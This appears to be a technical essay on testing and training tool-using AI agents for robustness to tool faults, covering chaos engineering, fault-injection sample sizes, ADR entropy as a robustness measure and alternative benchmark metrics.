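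Basiri and colleagues point out that past outages are a good source of realistic faults. For agents, incident reports could supply the silent faults that error logs miss, provided somebody eventually noticed them. But a list of known faults is never complete. At Netflix, one service passed a test in which its calls returned errors. In a real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The fault injector, FIT, had not simulated this and could produce only one type of error at each point in the code.

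Chaos engineers can also search combinations of faults. One method, lineage-driven fault injection, works backwards from a successful result. Netflix applied it to the start-up sequence of its devices, which involves about 100 services. According to Andrus in InfoQ, trying every combination would have taken about 10³⁰ experiments, but the method covered them with 200. Agents behave less predictably than ordinary services, so a trainer would need to repeat each experiment many times.

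The limits on blast radius and working hours serve little purpose in simulated training, where a failure harms nobody. A trainer can safely make every tool fail in every episode, but the agent would then learn badly.

### Fault tests on deployed agents

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends chaos engineering for agents, with fault-injection experiments at least once a month. Each scenario should have written criteria for how much degradation is acceptable, which fallback should take over and how quickly the agent should recover. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a plugin for an agent toolkit that intercepts tool calls and substitutes timeouts, network errors or corrupted responses, without changes to the agent's code. Developers use it in evaluations while they build an agent. Neither source is evidence that companies inject faults in stages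 for an agent's real users. Evidence from production is also limited for ordinary software. A review of chaos engineering practice, *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), found surprisingly few sources that cover experiments in production, although such experiments are one of the method's main principles.

The same tools could be used for a staged live test of an agent, but stopping the test would be less effective. When Netflix ends an experiment, viewers can start their videos again. An agent that has read a false balance may already have sent a refund, and switching off the injector won't reverse it. The first live stages should therefore require human approval for any action the agent can't undo.

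The sample also has to be big enough to show a problem. Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fault that lowers this by 10 points, the test needs about 200 tasks in each group, and the fault makes about 20 additional tasks fail. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point drop, it needs about 1,800 tasks in each group, and about 53 additional tasks fail. Looking for the milder weakness harms more customers because the test has to run much longer. It is therefore better to measure small weaknesses in simulation and use live tests mainly to check for large ones that simulation missed.

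## Does a wider range mean a more robust agent?

ADR widens a range only when the agent copes at its edge, so wider final ranges are some evidence of robustness. Akkaya and colleagues combined all the widths into one number, ADR entropy, and found that it rose together with success on the real robot hand. ADR entropy is useful within their project, but it depends on so many of the designer's choices that comparing it between projects means little.

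### ADR entropy

ADR entropy is the average logarithm of range width:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L)$$

Here $d$ is the number of randomized parameters, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the bounds of parameter *i*. The unit is nats per dimension.

Suppose a trainer randomizes delay and friction, with range widths of 2 and 0.5. The logarithms of the widths are 0.69 and −0.69, and their average, the entropy, is 0. If ADR doubles the delay range to 4, the entropy rises to 0.35. Doubling the friction range instead would raise it by the same amount. A policy with widths of 4 and 0.25 also has an entropy of 0, although it trains on twice the original range of delay and half the original range of friction.

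The logarithm gives early steps far more weight than late ones. With ADR's step of 0.02, widening a range from 0.02 to 0.04 takes one step and adds 0.69 to that parameter's term. Widening it from 1 to 2 adds the same amount but takes 50 steps. A range that is still a single point has zero width, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the entropy has no finite value until every parameter's range has widened at least once.

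### Entropy and success on the real hand

The team first compared entropy with success in the block task, where a perfect trial had 50 successes. They ran each policy for 500 trials in simulated environments with manually set ranges and ten trials on the real hand.

| Policy for the block | Training time | ADR entropy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
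| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Hand-set ranges | 13.8 days | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | Long run, larger scale | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | Long run, larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

For the policy trained with hand-set ranges, the team froze the network, let ADR adjust the ranges until they stopped changing, and reported the entropy of the final ranges as an upper bound.

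Ranking the six policies by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by success on the real hand. Success in simulation gives a different order, with the policy that had hand-set ranges in third place, though that policy managed only 2.7 successes on the real hand. The simulated test favored this policy because it used the same ranges the policy had trained on.

The Rubik's cube results follow the same pattern. The last two columns show how many of the ten trials ended with the policy having completed half of the scramble and all of it, respectively.

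| Policy for the cube | ADR entropy | Average successes (± standard error) | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | −0.569 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| ADR, two weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADR, XL | 0.467 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 3 | 1 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 6 | 2 |

As entropy rose from −0.565 to 0.806, the networks that locate the cube in camera images also became more accurate on real images, with average position error falling from 7.6 to 6.2 mm. Their orientation error in simulation rose from 5.0 to 15.8 degrees over the same period because ADR kept producing harder images.

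### What ten trials can show

Ten trials are enough to establish large differences. In the block task, the large ADR policy and the policy with hand-set ranges trained for the same time with the same computing budget. Their averages differ by 10.6 successes, almost three times the standard error of the difference. The equivalent comparison for the cube, 3.8 against 1.8, is less certain because the difference is just under two standard errors.

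Ten trials per policy are too few to show whether the XXL cube policy is better than the XL policy. Their averages differ by 9 successes, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.5. Detecting a true difference of 9 with 80% probability would have taken about 40 trials per policy. The success rates are also imprecise, since 6 successes in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the XXL policy is better, range width explains little of the difference, because an entropy gap of 0.012 means its ranges were only about 1% wider on average.

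The hardware adds uncertainty that a standard error doesn't include. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the block policy from OpenAI's previous project on their modified robot, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0.

More trials would not show whether the wider ranges caused the improvement. The small, medium and large block policies are snapshots of one training run, so entropy and training time rose together, and the XL and XXL policies also had more computing power. The comparison at equal training time is the best evidence that the ranges matter, but it includes only one trained policy of each kind.

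A wide range doesn't guarantee a skilled agent. The frozen XL ranges had an entropy of 0.305 from the first episode, before the policies trained on them from scratch could turn a block at all. ADR entropy indicates the agent's skill only because the performance gate stops the ranges from widening until the agent copes with the current ones.

### Changes in entropy without a change in the agent

Entropy depends on the units used to record each parameter. Widening a range of tool delays from 1 second wide to 10 seconds wide raises that parameter's term by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Recording the original range in milliseconds instead of seconds raises the term by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, though the delays stay the same. In a set of ten parameters, that change of unit raises the entropy, which is an average over the parameters, by 0.69 nats. This is almost as much as the 0.74 difference between the hand-set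 ranges and the best ADR policy in the block task.

OpenAI's simulator uses an abstract scale for its parameters, but the conversion to physical quantities is also a choice. The formula for cube size multiplies the abstract value by 0.15 in an exponent. With 0.30 instead, the same range of sizes would be half as wide on the abstract scale, and its entropy term would be 0.69 lower. The formula for action delay uses the absolute value of the parameter, so a range from −1 to 1 produces the same delays as a range from 0 to 1. If ADR moved the lower bound from 0 to −1, it would add 0.69 to the entropy term without adding any new environments.

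The performance threshold matters just as much. In Bench2Robust, the untrained model's success falls as the fault rate rises. By interpolation between the tested rates, a threshold of 50% success would let the fault rate rise to about 9%, and a threshold of 30% would let it rise to about 28%. The second range is about three times as wide, a difference of 1.1 nats, for the same model.

Designers can also raise the entropy, which is the average log width of the ranges, by adding parameters that make no difference to the agent. Two parameters that each have a width of 1 give an entropy of 0. If the trainer also randomizes the length of an ID number that the agent never uses, and ADR widens that range to 4, the entropy rises to 0.46. Removing a parameter whose range does not widen can also raise the entropy. Even when all the parameters matter, wide ranges can contain combinations that the agent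 always fails, because ADR tests one bound at a time.

Akkaya and colleagues divide entropy by the number of parameters to compare different sets of them, but their vision results make such comparisons doubtful. The network that located the block had an entropy of 0.922 after two and a half hours of training, while the best network for the cube had only 0.806 after 75 hours. The cube network also had to estimate the angles of the cube's faces, so the difference probably reflects task difficulty.

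### Entropy of fault kinds

When an injector chooses among kinds of fault, entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and has a maximum. The injector in Bench2Robust chooses among ten outcomes for each call, nine faults and a clean result. Entropy is highest, at ln 10 or about 2.3 nats, when each outcome has a probability of 10%. A trainer who maximized this entropy would push the fault rate toward 90%, a level that hardly any deployed agent will meet.

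Entropy is also a poor guide to difficulty, since it is zero both when every call works and when every call times out. Bench2Robust's mix, with 60% clean calls, has an entropy of 1.54 nats. The table below gives the entropy at this and lower fault rates, assuming that the nine faults keep their relative shares. It also lists the success rates of the untrained model and of the same model after fault training and with its memory aid.

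| Fault rate | Entropy | Untrained: success | Untrained: gap | Trained, with aid: success | Trained, with aid: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31 | 53.2% | 11.1 points | 62.2% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 0.54 | 49.0% | 15.3 | 61.4% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 35.3% | 29.0 | 56.0% | 7.9 |
| 40% | 1.54 | 21.6% | 42.7 | 43.8% | 20.1 |

The entropy column is the same for both agents because it describes the injector. A tester has to compare the other columns to learn which agent is more robust.

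### Four measures for tool-using agents

The most common measure is the robustness gap at fixed fault rates. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks at a 40% fault rate. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. The one increase was within the noise for a set of only 50 tasks.

The gap can be a misleading way to rank agents that differ in basic ability. On telecom tasks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 1.8 points to faults and the larger GLM-4.7 lost 21.1. But GLM-4.7 still completed 68.4% of the tasks with faults, against 19.3% for Qwen3. Reports of the gap should therefore always include the two success rates used to calculate it. Measuring the gap at several fault rates also helps, because the trained agent in the table appears nearly unaffected by faults at a 10% rate but is clearly affected at 40%.

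The highest tolerable fault rate is the rate up to which success stays above a chosen level. For a level of 50%, interpolation puts it at about 9% for the untrained model and about 30% for the trained model with its aid. For a level of 60%, it is about 2% and 13%, respectively. These estimates come from one test run, and those for the 50% level are uncertain by three or four percentage points either way.

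This measure is the closest to ADR's idea of a range, but its threshold and unit are explicit. An operator can also compare it directly with the failure rate in the logs. Its weakness is that it depends on the level chosen. Neither agent completes 70% of these tasks even when every tool works, so the measure is undefined for both at that level.

Success over repeated runs shows whether an agent can be relied on for a particular task. An agent that solves every task half the time has the same average as one that always solves half of the tasks, but only the second is dependable on any of them. Chen, Cai and colleagues ran each task four times and reported the average success rate and "Pass@4". Pass@4 is always higher than the average, so it must count tasks that the agent solved at least once, because the share solved in all four runs could never exceed the average.

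Training with noise let the agent solve more tasks but apparently didn't make it more dependable on the tasks it could solve. On retail tasks with noise, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with NoisyAgent had an average success rate of 36.4% over four runs and solved 61.4% of the tasks at least once. It therefore solved each of those tasks in about 2.4 of the four runs on average. The model trained without noise averaged 31.8% and solved 54.4% of the tasks at least once, or about 2.3 runs per solved task. In the other five domains, both models solved these tasks in 2.2 to 2.7 runs on average, and neither was consistently higher.

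The figures also imply that the NoisyAgent model solved at most 28 of every 100 retail tasks in all four runs. Per 100 tasks, it had about 146 successes in 400 attempts, and 61 of those were the first success on a task. That leaves about 84 further successes, and each task solved in all four runs accounts for three of them. The true number could be much lower, and reporting it would have required no extra experiments.

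**Success on kinds of fault never trained on** is the hardest test, and the closest to OpenAI's transfer of its policies to a real robot hand. Few agent experiments include it. According to a comparison by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, NoisyAgent's training covers the same five kinds of fault as AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark its developers tested it on: timeouts, server errors, malformed responses, partial data and wrong values. Neither includes rate limits, authorization errors, changed parameters or stale values.

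Bench2Robust has the same limitation because it trains and tests on the same nine faults. Its transfer experiments change the domain, for example from shop tasks to airline bookings, but keep the faults the same. The best available evidence is still ToolRL-DR's improvement on runtime errors left out of its training.

A trainer could fill the gap by splitting the nine faults into three groups and training three agents, each with a different group left out. One group should contain all three silent faults, because an agent that has practised only with error messages may not have learned to check plausible results. The trainer would then test each agent on the group it had not seen and compare it with a fourth agent trained on all nine faults, to measure how much the missing practice hurt performance.

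### When range width is informative

Range width is a reasonable indicator of progress within a single training run, where the parameters, scales and thresholds stay the same and a gate controls every expansion. The trainer can identify which parameter is causing trouble by checking which range has stopped widening, but this requires looking at the individual ranges and not only at their average.

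Comparing agents requires giving them all the same test. The method Akkaya and colleagues used for policies trained on hand-set ranges would work here. The tester freezes each agent, lets the bounds move under the same rules, and records where they stop. The result shows what each agent tolerates, regardless of the ranges it trained on.

For tool faults, the tester could do this separately for the rate of each kind of fault. With seven candidate rates from 5% to 35%, three tests are enough to find the highest rate the agent can handle, if success falls steadily as the rate rises. At 240 episodes per test, nine kinds of fault need 6,480 episodes, or about 450 million tokens at the 70,000 tokens per episode that the untrained Bench2Robust model used. The tester would get nine separate limits, such as "timeouts up to 25% of calls, stale values up to 5%". Averaging their logarithms would hide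 the low limit for stale values, which is the one an operator most needs to know.

Even when an agent's limit is well measured, raising it beyond the conditions the agent will meet isn't useful. If a service fails on 5% of calls, an agent that tolerates a 30% failure rate isn't obviously a better choice than one that tolerates 15%, and the operator should choose between them by their success rates at 5%.
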